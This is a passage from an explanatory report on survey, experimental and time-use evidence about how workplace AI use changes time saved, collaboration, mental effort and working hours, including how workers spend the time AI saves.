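| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | Uses AI for work at least monthly (45%) | More than 2 hours | At least 58 minutes |
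| Suh and Oh, mid-2025 | Used AI for work in the previous week (37%) | 1 hour 31 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | Has used a chatbot for work | 1 hour 7 minutes | – |

The Northeastern figures are minimums, calculated as if the 9% who save eight hours or more save exactly eight, the other 24% save exactly one, and nobody else saves any time.

#### Users and non-users

Estimates differ largely because they average over different groups of workers. The Korean survey's 3.8% saving covers only people who had used AI for work in the previous week. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4%, because most had not used it that week. Suh and Oh also found that 51.8% of workers had used AI for work at some point. Averaging the same total savings over that group gives about 2.7%, almost exactly the Danish figure, which also covers people who rarely use a chatbot.

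Light use also helps explain why the Danish savings are so small compared with the gains of 15% or more that experiments often find. The typical Danish user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and on those days spent only 5% to 6% of working time using it.

#### The question

The surveys also differ in what respondents have to estimate. The tracker implies that an hour of AI use saves 21 minutes. Danish users spent 2.2% of their hours using chatbots and saved 2.8%, or 76 minutes for every hour of use. The gap probably comes from differences in what people count as using AI, rather than from Danish users being three or four times as skilled.

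In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the time saved per minute of AI use depends heavily on whether editing counts as use. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, participants with ChatGPT spent about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text, then 14 minutes editing it, and finished ten minutes sooner than participants without ChatGPT. They saved ten minutes for three minutes of use if editing doesn't count, or for 17 minutes of use if it does.

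Reported savings may also leave out the time spent checking and correcting AI output. The Miami Herald reported on a survey in which AI users said they saved roughly 11 hours a week but spent more than six hours checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, the true saving is under five hours. Glean, which sells AI to companies, sponsors the institute behind the survey, which is another reason to be careful with the 11-hour figure.

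The difference between the Census and Northeastern surveys is harder to explain. In the Census data, 15% of people who had used AI in the previous week saved more than four hours, which is about 6% of all workers. In the Northeastern survey, 9% of all workers saved at least eight. The Northeastern survey took place a few months later, when AI use had probably grown a little, but that can't account for such a difference. The Census question was about one particular week, while the Northeastern survey covered weekly savings in general, and some of its respondents may have been thinking of their best weeks. Its sample also wasn't random, and heavy AI users may be more likely to take online surveys.

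European surveys disagree even more. The European Central Bank found that 52% of workers used AI in 2026, on about three days a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* reported that the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. If half of all workers saved three hours, the average across the workforce would be about 4% of working time. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put the saving across all workers at 1.4% in Europe and 2.3% in the United States. Whether European users save more or less time than American users therefore depends on the survey.

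### What this implies for frequent users

None of these surveys reports the average saving for frequent users as Gallup defines them, but the tracker allows a rough estimate. Frequent users presumably save at least as much as the average user, which is nearly two hours a week. In the second quarter of 2026 they made up 30% of employees in Gallup's survey. If they accounted for all the time saved in the tracker, they would each save just under three hours a week. The average frequent user therefore probably saves between two and three hours a week, or about 25 to 35 minutes a working day. The true average could be higher if many of them save far more than four hours, the most the tracker counts.

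## Why do most frequent users report no change in collaboration?

The most likely reason is that most AI tools help one person at a time. An employee can start drafting reports with a chatbot without asking anyone, but can't shorten the weekly team meeting alone. Alternatively, people may ask their colleagues fewer questions but spend more time reviewing each other's work, so the total time they spend collaborating barely changes. Or they may spend as much time together as before but use it differently. Both happen among software engineers, but there is little evidence on how common they are elsewhere.

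### Developers report a similar pattern

In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers about how AI had changed their work. They invited people from 56 open-source communities, which develop software that anyone can use and modify. They received 688 responses, of which 415 were valid. Of these 415 respondents, 91% were men and 82% had more than five years of experience. They counted developers who used AI "often" or "always" as frequent users, a vaguer definition than Gallup's.

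The table shows the share of developers who reported no positive change on each of the survey's four items on meetings and email. The researchers counted fewer meetings, less time in meetings and less time answering email as positive changes, but they also counted writing more emails as positive.

| Item | Frequent users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meetings attended | 93.1% | 90.8% |
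| Time spent in meetings | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Number of work emails written | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| Time spent responding to email | 76.3% | 82.3% |

These shares may include people who reported a change for the worse, such as more meetings. But on every item, over 70% of frequent users chose "no change". If AI were reducing meetings, frequent users should also have been more likely than other developers to report having fewer of them, and they were not.

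The rest of their work changed much more. Among frequent users, 56% reported completing more work items, such as tasks and bug fixes, compared with 9% of less frequent users. 75% of frequent users also reported no increase in time writing code, and 61% reported no increase in time searching the web for work. Afroz and colleagues conclude that frequent users spend less time on both activities, much as Gallup's frequent users report less time writing and searching. The 75% and 61% figures are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because "no increase" can include people whose time stayed the same.

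### Most AI tools help one person at a time

Afroz and colleagues suggest that collaboration stayed the same because AI tools mainly support individual tasks, and because collaboration depends on people reaching a shared understanding, which is hard to automate. They didn't test either explanation, but one result fits these explanations: about 24% of frequent users reported spending less time answering email, while only 8% reported spending less time in meetings. The Copilot experiment at 66 firms found the same contrast, which its researchers attributed mainly to people needing their colleagues' agreement to change meetings. The survey evidence is weak, though, because 18% of less frequent users also reported spending less time answering email, and a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance in a survey of 415 people.

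On a team of six that meets for an hour every week, one member might have a chatbot summarise the background papers and arrive knowing what the team needs to decide. The meeting would still take an hour, because the other five would want to go through the papers. Since 32% of US employees use AI frequently, a typical team of six would have about two frequent users, and teams at technology companies would have more.

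Gallup's other surveys also suggest that AI has changed individual work more than shared work. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI reported a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency. Only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Gallup concludes that the benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks. But strongly agreeing that AI has "transformed" work is a high bar, and many of the other 86% may have seen smaller changes.

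Managers have more power than most employees to change how a team works, because they can cancel a meeting or decide who reviews what. Meinen and Mulherin report in *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture* that 33% of employees who strongly agree that their manager champions AI say it has transformed how work gets done in their organisation, compared with 4% of other employees. This fits the idea that shared work changes only when someone with authority changes it. However, managers may be more willing to champion AI where it has already transformed the work.

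Some newer tools are meant for whole teams. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes Team Agent, an AI system with its own account in a team's chats, shared documents and code repositories. Its developers designed it to act without waiting for a prompt and to help with background coordination. An employee whose team uses such a tool might well report a change in collaboration. But the chatbots that most AI users rely on typically answer one person's questions and don't take part in the team's other conversations.

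### Can AI stand in for a teammate?

On some tasks, one person with AI can do as well as two people without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, employees developed ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

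The final analysis covers 791 people and 550 proposals. The table compares average quality with that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are).

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

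If scores followed a bell curve, an average proposal from one person with AI would beat about 64% of proposals from people working alone without it, and an average proposal from a pair without AI would beat about 60% of them. Among people with AI, working with a partner made almost no difference to average quality, although the margin of error is wide enough that there could be a modest benefit.

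AI also provided some of the expertise that a partner would have brought. Research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI. People who used AI reported more positive emotions than people who worked alone without it.

These results suggest that Procter & Gamble could get similar early-stage ideas from half as many people. They don't show that companies are breaking up their teams, because the researchers decided who worked with whom. If a company keeps its two-person teams and gives both members a chatbot, they may spend just as long together as before. Procter & Gamble does have a reason to change, since its executives told the researchers that it was hard to find time for both departments to meet. But even if a chatbot helps them come up with a good idea for a product,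 people still have to agree on budgets, suppliers and launch dates.

### Fewer questions, but more work to review

At some companies, employees already ask AI many of the questions they used to ask each other. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many now took such questions to Claude first. Some regretted the change. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. Others were glad not to take up a colleague's time.

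Even so, about half reported that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. These employees estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work. If half of them saw no change, it is plausible that a larger share of Gallup's frequent users, many of whom use AI only a few times a week, saw none. The comparison is rough, because the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond and the survey wasn't anonymous. Employees may also have been reluctant to criticise their company's product.

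One reason may be that people ask more questions in total. An Anthropic employee reported asking far more questions than before, with 80% to 90% of them going to Claude. If this person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50 altogether, colleagues would still get five to ten.

*Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) described a similar shift among employees in general away from asking co-workers. But most of these questions are probably short. Someone who asks colleagues five fewer three-minute questions a week spends 15 minutes less with them, and might reasonably report no change if they also have several hours of meetings a week.

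For the total to stay the same, some other kind of shared work would have to grow. One likely kind is reviewing colleagues' work, because AI lets people produce more work to review. In the developer survey, 25% of frequent users reported contributing to more code reviews, in which one programmer checks another's changes, compared with 10% of less frequent users. 84% of frequent users reported that AI had not reduced the time they spent on reviews. One developer resented spending more time reviewing a colleague's document than the colleague seemed to have spent on it. Afroz and colleagues counted code review as a measure of activity, not of collaboration, so their finding that collaboration stayed the same does not include this extra work.

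An employee who spends 40 minutes less a week on questions and 40 minutes more on reviews could truthfully report no change in collaboration. But it would be a coincidence if the two changes were nearly equal for more than half of frequent users. They were also observed in different groups, the drop in questions at Anthropic and the rise in reviews among open-source developers. Researchers would have to measure both in the same people to show that one offsets the other.

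#### Opposite changes for different people

Changes can also cancel out across a workforce when some people see an improvement and others see a decline. Gallup found this when it asked about workplace culture in early 2026. Among employees whose workplace had adopted AI, 24% said its culture had improved over the past year, 25% said it had worsened and 51% said it had stayed the same, according to Meinen and Mulherin. Employees in workplaces without AI reported slightly less change in both directions, with about 20% on each side and 59% seeing no change.

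Among employees in AI-adopting workplaces who said their culture was changing, 46% thought technology was at least somewhat responsible. They make up about 23% of all employees in these workplaces. The question covered robots and other automation as well as AI.

This kind of cancelling, where people who collaborate more offset those who collaborate less, cannot by itself explain the November result, because Gallup reported that most frequent users had noticed no change themselves. But "most" could mean as few as 51%. If the answers on collaboration were divided like those on culture, nearly half of frequent users would have noticed a change.

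### The same hours, used differently

Regular meetings can keep the time people spend collaborating steady even if what they do in that time changes. A team that once spent its weekly hour sharing updates might now read AI summaries of them beforehand and use the hour to argue about priorities. Its members might report no change in collaboration if they thought about hours, or a large change if they thought about the discussion.

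Anthropic's engineers have seen this kind of change. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, said work on the team could become lonely because everyone worked so much with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The company responded with hackathons and with lunches where employees show each other how they use Claude Code, according to *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026). A company spokesperson said pair programming used to mean working through a hard problem together and is now increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses the tools.

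An engineer who used to spend an hour a week solving problems with a colleague, and now spends that hour at one of these lunches, still collaborates for the same amount of time. But the company had to organise new ways for people to meet to keep those hours steady, and other employers may not do so. Anthropic's engineers also use agents far more than most employees do, so their experience may be an early sign of what will happen in other workplaces, or it may just be unusual.

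The time people spend collaborating and what they do in that time can also change together. One Anthropic employee said a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could shrink to a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues there to give feedback. That probably means fewer separate meetings, but the time people spend together may be more intense.

### Which explanation fits best?

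The best explanation for most frequent users is that their AI tools have little effect on meetings and other shared work. This explains why people can save time on email without spending less time in meetings, and why frequent and less frequent users in the developer survey gave such similar answers about meetings. It also doesn't depend on a coincidence. Some collaboration has clearly changed among the heaviest users, such as Anthropic's engineers, and the Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that it could change elsewhere if employers reorganised their teams.

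The evidence can't show how often people spend the same amount of time collaborating but use it differently. Meeting records and answers to a question about time would look the same whether a team used its hour as it always had or in a completely new way. Gallup's respondents may also have taken "collaboration" to mean how well people work together rather than how much time they spend doing it, and some might count a long exchange with a chatbot as collaboration.

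A better test would follow the same employees from before they got AI until several months afterwards. Researchers could count the questions they ask colleagues, measure the time they spend reviewing other people's work and note what they discuss in meetings. If questions fell and reviews rose by similar amounts, the two changes would be cancelling out. If both stayed the same but the discussions changed, employees would be collaborating for the same amount of time but on different things.

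## Why do most frequent users report no change in mental effort?

AI probably makes some tasks easier without much changing how hard the working week feels. Even regular users spend most of their week on work that doesn't involve AI, and the time they save may go to tasks that need more concentration than the ones AI took over. When researchers ask about particular tasks, weekly AI users usually report less mental effort with AI than without it. But workers who have to supervise AI closely report more effort and fatigue.

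### Less time can mean harder minutes

An employee might once have spent an hour on a monthly report, with 40 minutes for typing up routine paragraphs and 20 for working out what the figures mean. Now a chatbot writes the routine paragraphs. The employee spends five minutes specifying what they should cover, ten checking and correcting them, and the same 20 on the figures. The report takes 35 minutes instead of 60, but the employee has to concentrate throughout.

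Suppose a minute of routine typing takes 2 points of effort and a minute of anything else takes 6. The report used to take 200 points and now takes 210, so the effort per task has hardly changed, but the effort per hour has risen from 200 points to a rate of 360. How tired the employee is at the end of the day depends partly on how they spend the 25 minutes saved. The total for the original hour is 210 points if they take a break and 360 if they do more work as demanding as the report.

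Gallup's question doesn't distinguish between these measures. Kemp refers only to "mental effort", so this employee could truthfully answer "no change" when thinking of the report, or "more" when thinking of a typical hour. Most respondents probably give an overall impression of how hard their work feels, which is closest to effort per hour. Tiredness also depends on how long someone works, so an employee who concentrates no harder but works longer may still go home more tired.

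### On single tasks, AI users report less effort

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University asked about effort one task at a time. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI at work at least once a week, a slightly lower threshold than Gallup's for frequent use. Each respondent described three times they had used AI for work, if possible one to create something, one to find or work with information, and one to get advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples.

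For each example, respondents compared how much effort six kinds of thinking took with and without AI. They could skip any kind the task didn't involve. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts of the answers.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts and information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
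| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Checking drew about three times as many reports of extra effort as any other kind of thinking. Respondents' comments suggest why. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it tended to invent material supporting his argument, so he had to verify the results by hand. Another respondent decided that making AI-generated code fit his existing code took more effort than writing the new code himself.

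But such cases were a minority. Even for checking, respondents reported less effort in more than half of the examples. If checking usually cancelled out the effort saved on drafting, far more people should have reported that checking had become harder.

#### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Checking may have felt easier partly because some people did less of it. Respondents reported doing some critical thinking in 59% of the examples, and they were less likely to report it when they were confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking, which would lower a 59% chance to roughly 42%.

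By contrast, respondents who were confident they could do the task without AI were more likely to think critically about the result, and they reported somewhat more effort in applying and checking it. They presumably knew what a good answer looked like and could see what needed fixing.

People may be most confident in AI on simple tasks that never needed much critical thought, such as making a paragraph sound more professional, so these patterns don't show that trusting AI makes people careless. Some people had other reasons not to check AI's output. A sales representative with a daily quota didn't have time, and a marketing employee left the checking to another part of the team, which moved some of the effort to a colleague who might not have been using AI.

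The sample also differs from Gallup's. The respondents came from an online research panel, 72% were under 35, and only 6% lived in the United States. Lee and colleagues add that some respondents confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, so a satisfying answer from a chatbot could have lowered all six ratings. Still, the answers lean so consistently in one direction that AI probably did make many of these tasks feel easier.

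### Supervising AI can be tiring

Some workers find AI exhausting. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and their co-authors reported on a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. They use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Workers described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, and some had to step away from their computers.

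The main strain came from overseeing AI. Workers whose use of AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Reading and interpreting text from a chatbot counts as high oversight, while leaving an AI agent to finish an administrative task needs less. The number of AI tools may also matter, since workers using up to three reported higher productivity, but productivity was much lower among those using four or more.

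Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people were getting a lot more done but felt they had too many decisions to make. A task like the monthly report may take less effort, but the worker gets through more tasks and has to make decisions and check work more often.

Marketing had the highest rate of brain fry of any job function:

| Job function | Workers reporting AI brain fry |
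|---|---|
| Marketing | 26% |
| Human resources | 19% |
| Software engineering and development | 18% |
| IT | 16% |
| Management and leadership | About 9% |

These figures, from ITPro, imply that at least 74% of workers in every function did not report brain fry. Managers had a low rate even though leaders and managers are more likely than other employees to be frequent users in Gallup's surveys. If frequent use were enough to cause brain fry, managers should have one of the higher rates. Brain fry may depend more on what people have to do with the AI's output than on how often they use AI.

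#### Less burnout, but no less mental fatigue

Workers who used AI for routine and repetitive tasks reported less burnout but not less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources. This fits Gallup's result. Handing over dull work can make a job more pleasant without making it less mentally demanding, since dull work is often tedious because it needs little thought. An employee who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets may be happier but still concentrate as hard as ever on everything else.

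BCG's survey compares different workers, not the same workers before and after they started using AI. Jobs that need close oversight of AI may have been demanding anyway, perhaps because mistakes are costly or deadlines are short. The definition of brain fry also names AI as the cause, so tired workers have to judge whether AI is what made them tired. Workers with brain fry reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*. Fatigue could cause the mistakes, or a job that is going badly could cause both.

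Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. That support may help, but well-run teams might have less brain fry for other reasons.

### Planning makes AI-assisted writing feel harder

How much effort AI-assisted work takes also depends on how people use the AI. In a planning experiment published in October 2026, Kewenig and colleagues tested "metacognitive scaffolds", prompts that make users plan and examine their own thinking. They randomly assigned 153 knowledge workers to use these prompts for their first brief and 144 to work without them. Both groups had the same chatbot and text editor. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees, and the other was about introducing hybrid work at a large company.

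The prompts first asked workers to specify their message, their readers, what they wanted those readers to do and how much detail to include. The prompts then offered choices about how to analyse the problem, how to structure the brief and what objections to consider. Neither group had the prompts for the second brief.

| Measure | First brief, with prompts | First brief, without prompts | Second brief, prompts used earlier | Second brief, never used prompts |
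|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

With the prompts, workers took 70% longer, rated their workload higher and found the AI less helpful, even though their briefs were better. They were also more likely to remember the topic, but only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

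The workload rating combines mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly people thought they had done. The clearest increases were in time pressure and frustration. Mental demand rose from 4.88 to 5.40, a rise small enough to be chance. So the planning may have made the work more annoying rather than much more mentally demanding. The extra workload also disappeared in the second brief.

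The workers who never had the prompts are the most useful comparison with Gallup's respondents. They spent about a third less time on their second brief than on their first, but their workload rating barely changed, from 3.96 to 3.93. If asked to compare the two briefs, they could truthfully have reported less time and no change in effort. People can therefore finish much sooner without feeling that the work has become easier. This result doesn't show how AI affects effort, because everyone used AI for both briefs and the time probably fell through practice.

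For the second brief, 40% of participants also copied much of the assignment's wording straight into the chatbot, despite the offer of a £20 bonus for the best briefs. They relied on the AI to interpret the assignment as well as write the brief.

### Many chatbot users feel lazy, and many check the answers

Shortcuts like this seem to be common outside experiments. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported on a May 2026 Elon University poll of 1,505 US adults, including 1,163 chatbot users. Fifty-one per cent of users said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using chatbots. Thirty-nine per cent felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

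However, 66% of users said they checked the accuracy of AI answers against other sources. Since 51% said they felt lazy at times, at least 17% of users must have reported both. The same person can put less effort into one question and more into another. Many more users said AI had improved their critical thinking (42%) than worsened it (8%), and the other half reported neither.

The poll is weak evidence about work, because people use most chatbots mainly for personal purposes. Among ChatGPT users, 55% used it only for personal reasons and 6% only for business. Feeling lazy also doesn't show that someone put in less effort. For example, someone may feel guilty about asking a chatbot to word a difficult email and then spend the morning on a harder problem.

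### Has effort held steady, or do the changes cancel out?

If AI affects only a small part of the week, overall effort could stay nearly the same even when AI-assisted tasks become much easier. The GenAI Adoption Tracker's figures for May 2026 imply that people who use AI for work spend about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week using it. If frequent users accounted for all of that use, they would average a little over eight hours each. Suppose they rate their usual effort at 6 out of 10, and AI reduces it to 4 for eight hours a week. Their weekly average would fall only to 5.6, which many people would call no change.

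Larger changes in effort could also cancel out within one person's week. An employee might find drafting easier but spend the time saved on harder work, or have an easy morning with a chatbot and a tiring afternoon checking several agents' work. Respondents to the survey by Lee and colleagues seldom reported extra effort, which suggests that changes rarely cancel out within a single task. They could still cancel out between tasks, which the survey didn't cover.

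Opposite changes in different workers are a poorer explanation because, as with collaboration, most frequent users reported no change in their own effort. Only the remaining minority could have had such changes, which might include marketing staff tired from checking AI text and administrators relieved to no longer do routine work.

For people who use AI for a few hours a week, the simplest explanation is that their overall effort has hardly changed. It is more plausible for the heaviest users that increases and decreases in effort cancel out, because AI affects enough of their week to noticeably raise or lower their effort.

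Gallup could test whether limited use explains the result by publishing daily users' answers separately from those of people who use AI a few times a week. If it does, "no change" should be less common among daily users. But a high share of "no change" among daily users could mean either that AI has little effect on their effort or that large increases and decreases cancel out.

Telling those two explanations apart would require effort ratings from the same workers over several months, starting before they get AI. Researchers could contact them at random moments during work to ask what they are doing, whether they are using AI and how hard they are concentrating, then ask each evening how tired they are. Giving AI to a randomly chosen half would separate its effects from those of a busy season or a new manager. If effort holds steady, the ratings should stay about the same for most tasks.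 If changes cancel out, drafting and searching should become easier while checking, or the work that fills the time saved, becomes harder.

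## What happens to the time that is saved?

Workers seem to put much of the time AI saves into more work, some of it outside their usual jobs. They also spend some of it fixing colleagues' careless AI output, and many say they finish earlier or get more of a break. How much time goes to each use is uncertain because the best studies rely on observing people at work or measuring their total hours, and neither method can show what someone did with a particular hour saved.

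An employee who saves two hours a week on reports could write more reports, start analysing the sales figures, fix a colleague's bad draft, or go home early. In each case, the employee could truthfully tell Gallup that the reports now take less time to write.

### Finishing early and taking breaks

Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. When asked what they did with the time AI saved, 39% said they finished work earlier, 26% said they did additional tasks and 15% said little had changed, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). But "finished earlier" could mean leaving at four o'clock instead of five, or finishing a report on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, which leaves open how the worker spent Wednesday.

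In the same poll, 46% of AI users said they had to handle more work after they began using AI, and only 5% said expectations had fallen. Lazer and colleagues similarly found that reports of rising expectations are most common where almost everyone uses AI. Hubstaff did not weight its results, so they are a better description of its respondents than of US office workers.

Zoom, which sells video meeting software, published a more positive poll in December 2026, conducted with the polling firm Morning Consult among more than 1,000 knowledge workers. Royle reported in Fortune that 76% of those who used AI said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day. Royle also writes that most are spending this time away from their desks, but the poll supports this only weakly. The 80% who chose "a genuine break" were saying what they would do with the time. The 70% who said AI was helping them step away from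 their screens are better evidence, although the figure doesn't show how often or for how long.

Longer breaks would fit the Danish finding that chatbot users' recorded hours have not fallen, because those records don't show what people do at work. Suh and Oh describe the time saved in Korea as a cut in "active hours at work", which could also happen without workers going home earlier.

### More tasks, and new kinds of task

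From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what people at a US technology company with about 200 employees did when AI made their work faster. They observed staff on site two days a week and held about 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design and other teams, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Their article, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), describes work intensification, which means doing more tasks, or working faster or longer, within a job.

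Employees took on tasks that someone else used to do. Product managers and designers, for example, began writing code. This created extra work for engineers, who had to review and correct the code their colleagues had produced with AI.

Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Sending a prompt takes so little effort that people did it over lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. They ran more tasks at once too, for instance writing code themselves while an AI produced another version. The company had not required anyone to use AI, so much of this extra work was voluntary, at least at first. Ranganathan and Ye warn that this can lead to burnout and poorer work.

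Observation is a good way to find out how work grows, but it can't show how much of the growth is due to AI. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison, and staff at a technology company may be unusually keen to try new tools. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's summary of the article (2026) also describes the research as ongoing.

#### More output from software developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each software developer's activity at a single company before and after adopting AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose by about 36% at adoption. Roughly a third of the rise came from developers being active on more days, and most of the rest from more pull requests per active day. After adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the rise was only about 15%, and extra active days accounted for about half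 of it.

Developers were also active at odd hours more often:

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

The time between the first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. According to the study, however, such measures overstate any increase in working time, because every extra piece of output leaves a timestamp. If a developer used to submit one change at 11:00 and now submits three, at 9:00, 11:00 and 17:00, their measured day would grow from zero to eight hours even if their working hours had not changed. The study's subtitle refers to a "2x mandate". If managers were demanding twice as much output, developers might have worked more even without better tools.

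### Longer hours in US time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used much broader data and found that people in jobs more exposed to AI work longer hours. The data come from the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask people to account for all 24 hours of the previous day, in 15-minute steps. Recalling yesterday is easier than estimating, as Gallup's respondents had to, how a typical week has changed since starting to use AI.

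The main sample covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023. The researchers left out the technology sector because they wanted to study industries that use AI, not those that invent it. They multiplied each person's daily hours by seven to get a weekly figure.

The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so the researchers ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much generative AI could help with their tasks. They compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If working time rose by three hours in highly exposed occupations and by one hour in others, the researchers would attribute the extra two hours to exposure.

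A worker in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure compared with one at the 25th percentile. The increase in work was nearly 11% of the sample's average of 35.2 hours a week. It appeared only in occupations where people did not already work long hours, which the researchers defined as an average of at least 45 hours a week in 2021.

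A second analysis covers all kinds of AI over the whole period from 2004 to 2023. The researchers used one of OpenAI's GPT models to score how closely each occupation's tasks matched the text of influential AI patents. The same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. Some of that gap reflects lasting differences between occupations. Managers, for example, already worked long hours before AI tools for their work were patented. Accounting for such differences reduced the figure to 1.15 hours.

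#### Why faster work could mean longer hours

Jiang and colleagues compare labour with coal in the nineteenth century. The economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal, because steam power would become worth using for more things. Similarly, if a consultant can produce twice as much analysis in an hour, clients may want more than twice as much analysis.

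The effect on hours also depends on who gets the benefit. Workers may choose to work less if the gain raises their pay enough, but they have no such reason if it goes to their employer or customers. The researchers found larger increases in hours where a few employers dominated local hiring and where firms faced strong competition for customers. AI can also make it easier for employers to monitor staff. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more after 2020 in those with higher exposure to AI monitoring.

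#### Is the estimate too large?

An effect of 3.75 hours a week is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. Gallup found that only 21% of US employees used AI at work in 2023. If half the workers in the more exposed occupations had used it, and none in the less exposed ones, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce that effect. Employers could have raised their demands on everyone in an occupation, including non-users, but probably not by that much within a year.

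Something other than chatbots may have lengthened the hours of exposed workers in 2023. The researchers adjusted for changes affecting a whole state or industry, but a change in office jobs across industries could still have affected the result. The Danish records, which identify people who actually used chatbots, rule out an average effect on hours of more than 2%. The long-run estimate of 1.15 hours is more believable, but many of the patents behind it cover older technology, such as auto-completion and handwriting tools. The diaries are better evidence that working hours did not fall sharply than that chatbots lengthened them.

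#### What monitoring software shows

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, also reported longer days among AI users in November 2026. It examined the activity of more than 9,100 employees at over 450 companies from April to September. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that people who didn't use AI were active for 7.6 hours a day on average, compared with 8.4 to 9.1 hours for heavy users, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes. AI may not be the cause of the longer days, because the comparison is between different people, and someone with a demanding job has both longer days and more reasons to use AI.

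In March, ActivTrak compared 10,584 users' activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Fortune (2026) reported that time spent on email rose by 104% and no category took less time. The randomised Copilot experiment instead found that time spent on email fell, and its result deserves more weight. Someone may start using AI because of a promotion or a busy project, and a before-and-after comparison would then wrongly attribute the extra email to AI. Williams (2026) noted in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* that ActivTrak's March report also found that the average workday had become slightly shorter across all the employees it monitored.

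### Repairing colleagues' AI output

Part of the time a writer saves with AI becomes extra work for the reader. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. It might be a long report that never answers the question, or slides with no context. The recipient has to work out what the sender meant, ask for a new version or redo the task.

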